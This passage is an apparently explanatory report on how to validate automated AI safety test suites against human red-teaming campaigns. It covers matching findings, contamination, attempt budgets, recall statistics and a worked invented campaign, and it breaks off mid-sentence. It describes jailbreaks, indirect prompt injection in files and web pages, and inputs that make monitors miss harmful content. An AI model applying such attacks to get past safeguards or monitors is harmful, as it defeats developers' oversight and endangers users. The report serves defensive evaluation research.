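# Validating automated AI safety suites against the findings of human red-teaming campaigns

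## What automated suites and human red-teaming campaigns each produce

Red teaming in AI development means deliberately attacking a model to learn how it fails. Testers mostly target large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and usually attack by writing prompts meant to draw out instructions for a crime, private data, or an action the user never authorised. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted after that year's DEF CON hacker conference that the term had become shorthand for this kind of prompt-based testing, although security professionals still use it for breaking into networks.

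The first red-teaming efforts relied mostly on people. By the time of OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company was using people, software and mixtures of the two. An automated suite is a set of tests that software runs against a model and scores, with no person attacking the model. Validating a suite against human findings means checking how many human-found failures it reproduces, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it rates failures as experts do. This is difficult partly because human testers produce a list of described failures, while a suite primarily produces a failure rate.

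### The human campaign

In a red-teaming campaign, human testers spend a bounded period trying to cause failures in a model or its safeguards (the filters and monitors a developer puts around the model) and recording what they find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into four steps: choose the testers, decide which version of the model they get, give them an interface and instructions, and afterwards sort the data and build tests from it. The choice of testers and model version affects what the campaign finds. OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour when choosing testers for GPT-4, but experience with misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but a failure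 found there may not exist in the product.

Many testers are contracted experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September 2026, reports that four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model through an interface that showed them at which stage the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) covers red teaming by specialist bodies (such as Thorn, on child safety), by crowdworkers and at public events. Governments also take part, and OpenAI triaged more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

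A bug bounty opens red teaming to outsiders and pays for qualifying reports. A public competition works in much the same way, with rules and a prize fund. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, runs a continuing series of challenges on its Arena, for which it claims more than 23,000 red-teamers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for breaking leading companies' models. OpenAI also has outside specialists question a model and fill in surveys about its capabilities, but it doesn't count this as red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards.

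These campaigns are human in that people choose the target and steer the attack, but they also use automated methods or testing software. Astra's four contractors combined their own skill with automated methods. AISI used both manual and automated attacks to find its jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse or make a monitor miss what it should catch. Contestants at DEF CON worked through Inspect, an open-source testing framework.

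### How a report becomes a finding

Testers typically submit a prompt and its response, or the whole conversation, with a category, a risk level such as low, medium or high, and a note explaining how they chose that level. Ahmad and colleagues describe this format. An agent that uses tools produces a longer record, and for Astra, OpenAI asked its contractors for attack trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what happened, so that its staff could reproduce the failures.

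Reviewers turn testers' reports into findings by confirming the failures and merging duplicates, so that each finding is one distinct failure. If five testers use the same trick, worded five ways, to get the same forbidden instructions from a model, their reports count as one finding.

Reviewers first have to decide whether the behaviour breaks a rule. Sometimes no rule exists, and OpenAI must then write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single bad response can be a fluke. At Generative Red Team 2, the DEF CON competition of 2024, the organisers counted behaviour as a flaw only if it significantly violated the model card, the document setting out how the model and its guardrails should behave. Participants had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. Even then, judges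 worked through the weekend to assess each report by hand, according to CSET.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), written for Scale AI, a company that sells this kind of testing, recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts and scoring the request separately from the response. Separate scores are useful because a detailed answer to a dangerous question is more serious than a detailed answer to a harmless question or a useless answer to a dangerous one.

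The length of the list depends on how strict the reviewers' criteria are. For Astra, a jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block and left the model able to do the task. The four organisations found none that qualified. That may be good news about the model, but it leaves no qualifying jailbreaks to measure a suite against.

### Static suites, adaptive attackers and the scorer

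A static suite replays a fixed list of prompts or conversations. OpenAI's static jailbreak test for Astra measures the share of adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity for which the model refused unsafe help. Attacker models wrote the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, to check whether Astra also resists attacks it had not trained on.

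Such a test gives every model the same questions, so one release is easy to compare with the next. But a high score shows only that attacks fitted to older models no longer work, which is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has written yet. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

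An adaptive attacker is an automated system, usually a language model, that changes its next attempt based on the target's replies. OpenAI ran such attackers against Astra over several turns and scored the model by its worst case, so that with a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. If each attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, the model would pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, it would pass about 90% of the time at ten attempts and about 37% of the time at a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, since the attacker learns from its failures and may also keep repeating similar attempts. Still, the calculation shows why an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test goals on which an attack succeeds, means little without the number of attempts.

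Both kinds of suite replace the human reviewer with a scorer, a program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure and how serious it is. In Astra's adaptive test, the criterion was whether a response could meaningfully facilitate a harmful request. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the same model with a benchmark that counts both outright blocks and "soft" refusals, which are responses that a jury of models judges to have no real substance. By that count, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. SecureBio had said of the previous model that non-refusals can differ substantively in risk, and a pass-or-fail count hides that difference.

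A flag, meaning a distinct result that the suite reports as a failure, is roughly equivalent to a tester's report that no one has reviewed yet. Comparing raw flags with confirmed findings would therefore mix two stages of the same process. The scorer also applies only the criteria it has, and CSET points out that an automation framework cannot decide which kinds of failure are worth testing for.

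### Old findings inside new suites

The two methods are less separate than the description so far suggests, because developers build suites out of what people found. DALL-E 3 is a well-documented case. Open-ended red teaming turned up gaps in several areas, among them images prone to spreading misinformation, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit pictures, and self-harm imagery. Ahmad and colleagues describe what OpenAI did next:

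1. It took the testers' prompts in selected areas as seeds.
2. It had GPT-4 write further prompts from them.
3. It used a GPT-4 classifier as scorer, to check that the language model which writes requests for DALL-E 3 either refused a forbidden prompt or rewrote it sufficiently.

"Selected" matters in the first step. Some human findings became tests and others presumably did not.

Anthropic describes a similar process, in which experts define a threat and probe the model ad hoc, then gradually standardise what works, and a language model generates hundreds or thousands of variations. Competitions also supply attacks for automated suites. OpenAI reports Astra's results on 1,810 curated attacks from a Gray Swan arena for indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. The estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts per scenario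 was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A suite therefore often includes findings from earlier campaigns. It will naturally reproduce them, so a fair comparison has to exclude them as contamination. Replaying old attacks can also miss new ones, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show. OpenAI replayed historical jailbreaks and found no material regressions, but when it searched for new techniques on the same model, it found additional jailbreaks that drew out help with developing software exploits and had to add mitigations.

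Developers present the two methods as complements. Business Standard describes Google DeepMind as running automated safety evaluations alongside manual red teaming by specialist teams, and OpenAI as pairing scalable automated evaluations with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) mentions Anvil, an Anthropic system that uses Claude to search for jailbreaks on its own. Practitioners were warier in *Organization Matters* (2025), which interviewed 15 red teamers. Eleven of them had high expectations of automated support but did not rely on the tools available to them.

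### Three claims about substitution

Someone who says that a suite can stand in for a campaign may mean any of three things:

- **Recovery:** the suite produces the failures that people found.
- **Same decision:** the suite would have led the developer to the same choice about release.
- **Greater yield:** the suite finds more failures than people do.

Suppose testers spend two weeks on a model and report 40 findings, of which 20 are low in severity, 12 medium and 8 high. The developer will hold the release as long as any high-severity failure remains unresolved.

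Suppose a human campaign finds 40 failures, eight of them high severity, and the release is put on hold because of those eight. A suite that reproduces only the 32 low and medium findings recovers 80% of what the testers found, but the model is released with eight serious failures. A suite that reproduces only two findings, both high, recovers 5%, but the release is still put on hold. A suite that finds 100 real failures, none above medium severity and none on the testers' list, has two and a half times the human yield and no recovery, and the model is again wrongly released.

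Readers usually take published numbers as evidence for a different claim from the one they support. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company's adaptive attacker succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These figures support the claim that the attacker has a higher yield, but they do not show which of the human successes it reproduced.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an AI agent system called ARTEMIS against professionals who break into networks with the owner's permission. ARTEMIS missed some vulnerabilities that the humans found. The researchers then had it look for four of them, with hints at five levels of detail and up to two hours per level, and it found each at least once. They concluded that it had trouble recognising vulnerability patterns rather than carrying out attacks.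 The sample is small, and testing a network differs from testing a language model. Still, the case shows that a tool may miss a failure unprompted even if it can produce it with hints. This matters when a suite replaces human testers, because nobody will be there to give it hints.

### When time is short

Developers often don't have time for both an automated suite and a human campaign. *Organization Matters* reports from interviews that much red teaming happens after a product is built and just before its public release. Ahmad and colleagues say that human red teaming takes a lot of working time and money, and warn that its results can become outdated because the model may change after testing ends. A suite can run again on each new version, but this can take a lot of computation. OpenAI estimates that one measured part of its automated red teaming of Astra took the equivalent of 200,000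 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, excluding the attackers' own computation.

A developer who relies on an automated suite a week before release may release a model with failures that human red-teamers would have found. Waiting for a full campaign, when the suite would have led to the same decision, uses weeks of expert time that could have gone to risks for which no test exists yet.

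## Setting up a fair comparison

The quickest way to compare a suite with a campaign is to compare their attack success rates, as OpenAI did in *GPT‑Red*. Comparing lists of failures takes much longer, because someone has to build the lists and decide which entries are the same. It is worthwhile because two success rates often measure different things.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and what the attacker has to work with. If any of these differs between two rates, the gap between them may have nothing to do with which attacker is better.

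The most obvious problem is the number of attempts. Published success rates usually measure the share of goals reached, where a goal is a forbidden request such as help with a phishing site. If one success per goal is enough, more attempts mean a higher rate. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack drew 392 responses per goal, and the older one drew only one.

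Suppose again that each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success. A tester with time for 40 attempts at a goal has about a 33% chance of reaching it. A suite that makes 500 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. The suite would look three times as good, although each of its attempts is no more likely to succeed than the tester's.

Chouldechova and colleagues also ran an experiment on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They sent it 160 plain requests with no jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a setting that makes replies very random. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different scorer.

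Correcting for the number of attempts afterwards requires a log of every attempt on every goal, because the average success rate doesn't contain enough information. An average of 1% per attempt could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every goal, or that attempts always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the others. After 500 attempts per goal, the expected share of goals achieved at least once is 99.3% in the first case and 1% in the second.

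The choice of goals matters too. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Complying would have clearly broken the policy in one case, been borderline in seven, and been clearly allowed in two. A suite full of such requests will produce a high success rate even when the model is behaving properly. Human testers often choose goals as they go and drop the unpromising ones, so a campaign may have no fixed set of goals from which to calculate a success rate.

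Finally, scorers make mistakes, and they may make different mistakes on different material. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the scorer is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. Those figures follow if the scorer has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one model, but 76% and 16% on the other. The same thing can happen with two attack methods. Some automated attacks add strings of nonsense that confuse the model, and scorers may mistake its confused replies for compliance.

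### Fixing the system and the policy

Even when a comparison uses lists of findings rather than success rates per attempt, the automated suite and the human red-teamers need to attack the same version of the model, with the same developer instructions, tools and filters.

Small differences in the filters can greatly affect the comparison. At DEF CON's Generative Red Team 2, participants attacked OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, while a second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful content. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a mistake that the organisers discovered while processing reports. When WildGuard detected harm, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal, which made jailbreaks easier. A suite run against a system with guaranteed refusals could have missed many of the participants'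 findings without being any worse at attacking.

Models also change during a campaign, and OpenAI notes that its testers may work on several versions. Organisers therefore need to record the version for each report. After the campaign, they replay every reported failure several times on the version that the suite will attack. They remove from the list any failure that no longer occurs on that version, since the suite cannot produce it.

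The harm policy, which defines what counts as a failure, has to be fixed just as early. Generative Red Team 2 changed what it rewarded during the event. Its judges wanted evidence of systematic flaws, but many participants submitted single prompts that had worked. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants then submitted so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. Whether a jailbreak earned money could therefore depend on when it was submitted.

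NIST, the US standards institute, had similar trouble in 2008 when it compared tools that scan code for security weaknesses. Its staff changed their criteria during the analysis and, by their own account, applied them inconsistently. A pilot on a few dozen old reports would reveal many such problems in advance. If the policy still has to change later, reviewers should revisit all their earlier judgments, on findings from both the testers and the suite.

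### Building the reference list

The reference list contains the campaign's confirmed findings. To merge duplicates consistently, reviewers need a unit of count.

Suppose testers get the same forbidden instructions out of a model in 12 conversations. Ten use role-play, one uses translation, and one spreads the request over several turns. A suite succeeds only with role-play. The count of what people found, and of what the suite recovered, depends entirely on the unit:

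| Unit of count | Human total | Recovered by the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 12 | 10 |
| Strategy and harm together | 3 | 1 |
| Harm reached | 1 | 1 |

Counting conversations gives the suite extra credit for reproducing attacks that testers happened to repeat. Counting harms gives it a perfect score for finding the role-play, even though it missed two other ways of getting the same instructions. A developer who blocked only the role-play would leave both open.

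Researchers in neighbouring fields have written rules for counting distinct findings. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) compared manual and automated security testing on a medical records system. They counted two vulnerabilities as distinct if a developer could fix each independently. When unsure, they counted them separately. This rule is harder to apply to a language model, because one round of training may fix several failures or only part of one.

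*Agents of Chaos* (2026), which catalogues attacks on AI agents, treats attacks as distinct only if they differ materially in mechanism, in the part of the system they exploit, or in the access they need. Differences in wording, objective or effect don't count. This suits a catalogue, but a developer making a release decision needs to distinguish a trick that draws out rude jokes from the same trick drawing out weapons instructions. For that purpose, it is better to count each combination of strategy and resulting harm separately.

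The worked examples from here on use one invented campaign that counts findings in this unit. Testers spend two weeks on a model, and reviewers confirm 310 failing conversations. After merging, the reference list has 120 findings: 55 low severity, 45 medium and 20 high. The same conversations would have given 48 entries if the reviewers had counted only the harms reached, and 26 if they had counted only strategies.

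Reviewers have to merge the suite's results by the same rule. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that automatically turns attack records into "findings", each with a prompt, a response, a score and a severity. This report calls those raw results, because nobody has reviewed them. OpenAI notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies, so a count of raw results would overstate the variety of a suite's attacks. Elder and colleagues had the same problem with code scanners, which could raise two alerts for a flaw that a person would document once. In the invented campaign, merging leaves the suite with 300 flags.

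### Deciding what counts as a match

The matching rule determines when a flag and a human finding are the same failure. In the invented campaign, a flag could match a finding if both use the same strategy to reach the same harm and the suite's example would pass review as a violation. Reviewers also need a catalogue of strategies with borderline examples, because "same strategy" can otherwise be interpreted very loosely. For example, if every attempt to disguise a request counts as one strategy, the suite will match nearly every finding.

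The rule for matching the suite's findings to the experts' should not depend on severity. Requiring equal severity ratings would exclude the pairs that the suite and the experts rated differently, which are the most important ones for a later comparison of ratings.

The two sides may report the same failure at different points. When NIST checked the output of code-analysis tools for known vulnerabilities in its 2010 exercise, it recorded where developers had fixed each flaw, where the program used the dangerous input, and points on the path between them, because a tool might report any of these. In a long conversation, a tester may likewise report the reply in which the model first complied, while the suite's scorer flags a more detailed reply three turns later. The matching rule should count these as the same failure.

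The same exercise also compared the tools with experts. Security specialists had about three and a half person-weeks in total to examine two programs. They found nothing in one and, after combining weaknesses with the same root cause, reported ten findings in the other. With help from NIST's staff, they then searched each tool's report for warnings related to each finding. This is close to what a red-teaming comparison needs, except that the people who had made the findings also decided whether the tools had reproduced them. Someone in that position may be too generous to a vague warning because they know what it should have said, or too strict because they want their work to look irreplaceable.

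Two reviewers who took no part in the campaign or in building the suite should therefore apply the rule separately. They see the two records in each pair in a common format and random order, without severity ratings or any sign of their source. A few pairs contain two human findings or two flags, so the reviewers cannot assume that every pair has one of each. A third person settles disagreements.

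With 120 findings and 300 flags there are 36,000 possible pairs, so a program has to shortlist the likely ones, for instance by harm category. Reviewers should also take a sample of the unmatched findings and search the flags by hand, in case the shortlist left out the right one. The two reviewers will agree on most pairs because most pairs obviously don't match, so a more useful figure is how often they agree when at least one sees a match.

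In the invented campaign, the reviewers match 84 of the 300 flags to findings, each to a different one:

| Severity of the finding | On the reference list | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| Medium | 45 | 33 | 12 |
| High | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 120 | 84 | 36 |

The other 216 flags have no match on the list. They may be false alarms or real failures that the testers missed, and the matching doesn't show which.

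### Keeping the list from the suite's builders

These numbers are informative only if the people who built the suite had never seen the red team's findings, because a suite built from those findings is bound to recover them.

If the builders had seen 60 of the 120 invented findings and written tests for them, the suite might recover all 60, plus 24 of the 60 they hadn't seen. The total would still be 84 of 120, but the 24 of 60 would be a better guide to how the suite will do on new failures.

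Deleting copied prompts from the suite isn't enough to make the comparison fair. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious add-ons for AI agents, distinguishes files that are identical, identical apart from formatting, or built on the same structural template. It uses the template groups to split its data, a sensible precaution against near-copies ending up on both sides. None of the three checks would catch an attack rewritten from scratch in different words, which language models are very good at doing. If the suite's builders learned a strategy from the campaign, it is safer to exclude the whole strategy from the test.

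Contamination can also make a suite look worse. If the developer trains the model on the campaign's findings before running the suite, many of the failures will be gone, and the suite will miss failures it might have detected in the original model. This is another reason to run the suite on the same version that the red-teamers attacked.

The real test is a held-out campaign, one that takes place after work on the suite has stopped:

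1. The builders freeze the suite, including any attacker model, its instructions and the scorer.
2. Testers who haven't seen the suite's results attack the fixed version of the model.
3. Reviewers build the reference list and lock it.
4. Someone outside the builders' team runs the suite on that same version, and the two reviewers do the matching.

Both sides can still use publicly circulating jailbreaks, because the suite will also have access to them when it replaces a campaign. But if testers use the same attacker model as the suite, that model's results will end up on the reference list. Organisers should either forbid the model or mark the findings that came from it.

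A held-out campaign can validate a suite only once. Once the builders learn which findings the suite missed, they will want to add tests for them, and they should. Those findings are then no longer held out, so validating the next version requires another campaign.

### Effort, access and skill

A suite may match a campaign's findings because the suite is good or because the campaign was weak. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found engagements that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals. Some worked through a chat window, while others had programmatic access to an agent. A claim that a suite found 70% of what humans found therefore means little without details of who the testers were, how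 long they worked and what access they had.

Human testers' skill is hard to standardise. In the penetration-testing study of the AI agent ARTEMIS, the best professionals combined automated scans with careful manual work, whereas weaker ones relied on their tools and missed things. Elder and colleagues used students with a median of one year's industry experience, who each spent three hours on exploratory testing. Their exploratory testing still found more severe vulnerabilities than the automated tools did. If the tools had done better, the students' inexperience would have been an obvious explanation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that averaging over everyone who enters a competition can also make people look worse than they are.

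The instructions that attackers receive also affect what they find. Feffer and colleagues tested this by changing only the instructions given to an automated attacker, using 45 versions adapted from real human red-teaming exercises. Across about 20,800 usable attacks on five open models, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Both comparisons are between different source texts, so other differences between those texts may explain the results. The experiment did deliberately vary the type of harm named, and this changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as switching to another target model (1.31). All the attackers were language models, so the effect on people could be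 larger or smaller.

The safest course is to give the human testers and the automated suite the same list of harms and to publish both sets of instructions. The instructions can't be identical, since people need rules of engagement and software needs an output format. But if only the testers' instructions mention cyber misuse, the suite will miss those findings for a reason unrelated to its ability.

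Access is easier to equalise. If human testers can see which filter blocked them, the suite's attacker should get that information too. Both sides should also have the same request limit, or the organisers should report the difference.

No single measure captures effort well. *GreyZone* (2026) notes that even among automated tools, an "attempt" may mean one malicious input or a whole sequence that adapts to earlier replies. Allowing each side the same number of attempts would also be unfair to software, whose main advantage is that it can make so many. Equal hours would instead put human testers at a disadvantage, because a thousand copies of an automated attacker can run at once. Equal cost is better, though it leaves out the months of work that went into building the suite. An organiser can at least report all of these figures, along with the testers' experience.

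Whether the suite and the human testers should have equal budgets depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know if software attacks more efficiently than people should give both the same budget. A developer considering replacing a two-week campaign with the suite should run the suite exactly as they would before a release and compare the results with the campaign's, even if the suite makes a million attempts and the testers make a few thousand.

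## Measuring how many human findings the suite recovers

Recall is the share of findings on the reference list that the suite also produces:

recall = matched findings / all findings on the reference list

In the invented campaign, reviewers matched 84 of the 120 findings, so the suite's recall is 70%.

The total numbers of vulnerabilities found by a suite and by humans are not enough to calculate recall, and neither are the success rates that OpenAI published for GPT-Red. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared an automated search with three human experts on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, allowing each side the same number of queries. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities and the experts found 12. Recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because these totals don't show how many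 of the experts' 12 vulnerabilities the search also found.

### How certain the figure is

A second campaign of the same kind would turn up a somewhat different list, and the suite's recall on it would differ too. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share *p* of *n* findings, its limits are

[*p* + z²/2n ± z √(*p*(1 − *p*)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

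with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 84 of 120, the interval runs from about 61% to 77%. The formula also works for small groups and extreme results. If a suite recovered 20 findings out of 20, the simpler textbook interval would have no width at all, whereas the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

Even 61% to 77% is probably too narrow, since the formula treats the findings as independent. The 120 findings came from only 26 strategies, and a suite that lacks a strategy will tend to miss everything the testers found with it. If the suite recovered either all or none of the findings from each strategy, the campaign would contain roughly 26 independent observations, and the interval would be about 51% to 84%. The right width is somewhere between those two. An analyst can estimate it by repeatedly sampling whole strategies at random, instead of single findings, and recalculating recall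 each time.

### Severity and type of harm

The overall figure mostly reflects failures that wouldn't delay a release, because 100 of the 120 findings are low or medium in severity.

| Severity | Recovered | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 55 | 73% | 60% to 83% |
| Medium | 33 of 45 | 73% | 59% to 84% |
| High | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34% to 74% |

The intervals overlap, so this campaign doesn't prove that the suite is worse at finding severe failures. But the results are also consistent with a suite that finds only a third of them, which a developer couldn't tell from the 70% figure alone.

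Some organisers will want to combine the rows into one figure that gives severe findings more weight. If a low finding counts 1, a medium 3 and a high 10, the suite scores 249 points out of 390, or 64%. A different suite that recovered all 20 high findings, 16 medium and one low would get the same score, even though the first suite misses nine high findings. The weights are also arbitrary. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the first suite's score rises to 68%.

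Recall should also be broken down by type of harm. Suppose ten of the twenty high-severity findings involve help with cyberattacks and the other ten involve an agent acting without permission. A suite that recovers all ten of the first kind and one of the second has the same 55% recall as a suite that recovers six and five, but the first suite is nearly useless for testing agents.

Such lopsided results are plausible. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared success rates challenge by challenge and found that automated approaches did best on tasks that required systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on tasks that required creative reasoning. Wei and colleagues deliberately made their system's search lopsided by removing the rule that it cover all six of its harm categories. The system still found 44 vulnerabilities, three fewer than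 before, but they all fell into two categories.

The cells become small. With ten findings in a cell, a recall of 50% has an interval of about 24% to 76%, so organisers should print the counts next to every percentage.

### Matching and repeated runs

The count of 84 matches depends on the rule that a flag and a finding must share both a strategy and a harm. A different rule could change the recall even if the suite's output stayed the same. If the reviewers accepted any flag with the same harm, they might match 102 findings and report a recall of 85%. If they required the same sequence of steps in addition to the same strategy and harm, they might match 60 and report 50%.

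The looser rule suits someone who only wants to know which harms are within reach. The organisers should choose the main rule before they see any results, and can then publish the figures from any other rule beside the main figure.

Suites that use a language model as the attacker also give different results from one run to the next. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three of its services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. A single run with GPT-4o-mini would therefore have had a 44% chance of missing at least one service. These are older models attacking a server, and newer models attacking a chatbot may vary less, but the study is a good reason to check how much a suite's results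 change between runs. According to Erdem, earlier studies of this kind typically reported one to ten runs per model.

Suppose that 72 of the 120 invented findings turn up in every run of the suite, 24 each turn up in half the runs, and 24 never do. One run recovers 84 findings on average, or 70%. Two pooled runs recover an average of 90, or 75%, and three recover 93, or 78%. The most that any number of runs can recover is 96. A developer who plans to run the suite once before each release should use the single-run average of 70%. A pooled figure is legitimate only if the developer will pool that many runs in practice.

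### Recall against budget

Like an attack success rate, recall rises with the number of attempts. To draw the whole curve, the organisers record the attempt at which the suite first produced each matched finding. For any budget, they count the findings that the suite had produced by then and divide by 120. For the invented suite, the results might look like this:

| Attempts | All findings | High severity |
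|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 of 120 (32%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 66 of 120 (55%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 50,000 | 80 of 120 (67%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| 100,000 | 84 of 120 (70%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The overall curve has almost levelled off by 50,000 attempts, but two of the four findings that the suite adds after that point are of high severity. A developer might reasonably stop there to save money, but would miss these findings.

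If attempts are independent, the expected recall after *K* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*K* over all findings on the list, where *pᵢ* is the chance that finding *i* appears on one attempt. The recall curve climbs steeply as the easy findings appear, then flattens when only the hard ones remain. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that the suite has found everything it can. For example, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts.

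Wei and colleagues published three points on a similar curve, but for the number of vulnerabilities found, not recall. Their search found 47 with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with 2,000 and 52 with no limit. Judging by the paper's efficiency figures, the unlimited search used around 4,700 prompts, so finding five more vulnerabilities than the 1,000-prompt search took nearly five times as many prompts.

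Settings that seem minor can change the curve. In another experiment on Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests and drew 49 replies to each under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. About 20% of single replies complied under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries was higher when the replies were more random. Randomness reduced the chance of success on many requests but raised it on many others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is sufficient for a success given enough tries. Two versions of a suite may therefore look equally good on the first attempt but have very different recall at the number of attempts a developer actually uses.

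Organisers should average the curve over several runs, draw a separate one for high-severity findings, and mark the planned budget on both. If the attacker is adaptive, they need fresh runs to average, because its later attempts depend on its earlier ones and shuffling them would not simulate a new run.

### Why the suite missed a finding

The hypothetical suite missed 36 findings. Reviewers can use its logs to work out why it missed each one. They first look for attempts that used the finding's strategy to pursue the same harm. If there are none, the suite never tried that combination. If there are some, the reviewers read the model's replies. If any reply is a real violation, the suite produced the failure but the scorer wrongly marked it as safe. If none is, the suite's attempts were too weak.

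| Reason for the miss | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tried the route | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Tried it too weakly | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Scorer passed the failure | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 9 | 36 |

Covering the 14 untried routes requires new strategies, or abilities that the suite lacks, such as uploading a file or writing in another language. More computation probably won't help with those, but it may well help with the 11 weak attempts, as may a better attacker model or longer conversations. For the 11 that the scorer passed, the builders can correct the scorer and rerun it on the saved replies, without making new attacks. If the corrected scorer caught all 11, recall would rise from 84 to 95 of 120, or 79%, although a scorer that flags more replies may also raise more false alarms.

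Wei and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time, and the losses roughly follow the same division. Without its curated starting prompts, the system found 28 vulnerabilities instead of 47. It found 35 without the step that develops promising prompts further, and 42 without the part of the scorer that compares replies by meaning. The five vulnerabilities lost in that last test may not all be scoring failures. The system also uses its scores to decide which prompts to develop, so some of the five may never have appeared in the replies.

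Logs can also be misread. During Erdem's tests, an overloaded service cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and an early draft of the paper counted these errors as safety refusals. A suite with the same fault would count server failures as safe behavior by the model. Other runs ended for reasons that had more to do with the attacker's persistence. The Qwen model stopped too early in 52 runs, declaring the attack finished, and GPT-4o-mini used up its 25 steps in 23 runs.

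The suite may also miss a finding for two reasons at once. If it never tried a route and its scorer would have passed the failure anyway, adding the strategy won't recover the finding. Reviewers can check for this by running the scorer on the testers' conversations for all 120 findings. For the untried routes, they can name the strategy to the attacker, much as the ARTEMIS researchers did with their hints. If the attacker then succeeds, it needed a longer list of strategies rather than more skill.

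### Estimating failures that neither search found

Recall covers only the failures that people found. In the invented campaign, expert review, which is part of measuring false alarms, confirms that 165 of the suite's 300 flags are real failures. These include the 84 matches. The other 81 are new and bring the total from both searches to 201 distinct failures. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many failures neither found.

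Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half the animals in the second batch have marks, the first catch presumably contained about half the population. Here, the suite found 70% of the failures that people had found. If it was equally good at finding failures that people had missed, the 165 failures it found are 70% of the total, so the total is about 236.

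The Chapman formula corrects this calculation for a bias in small samples:

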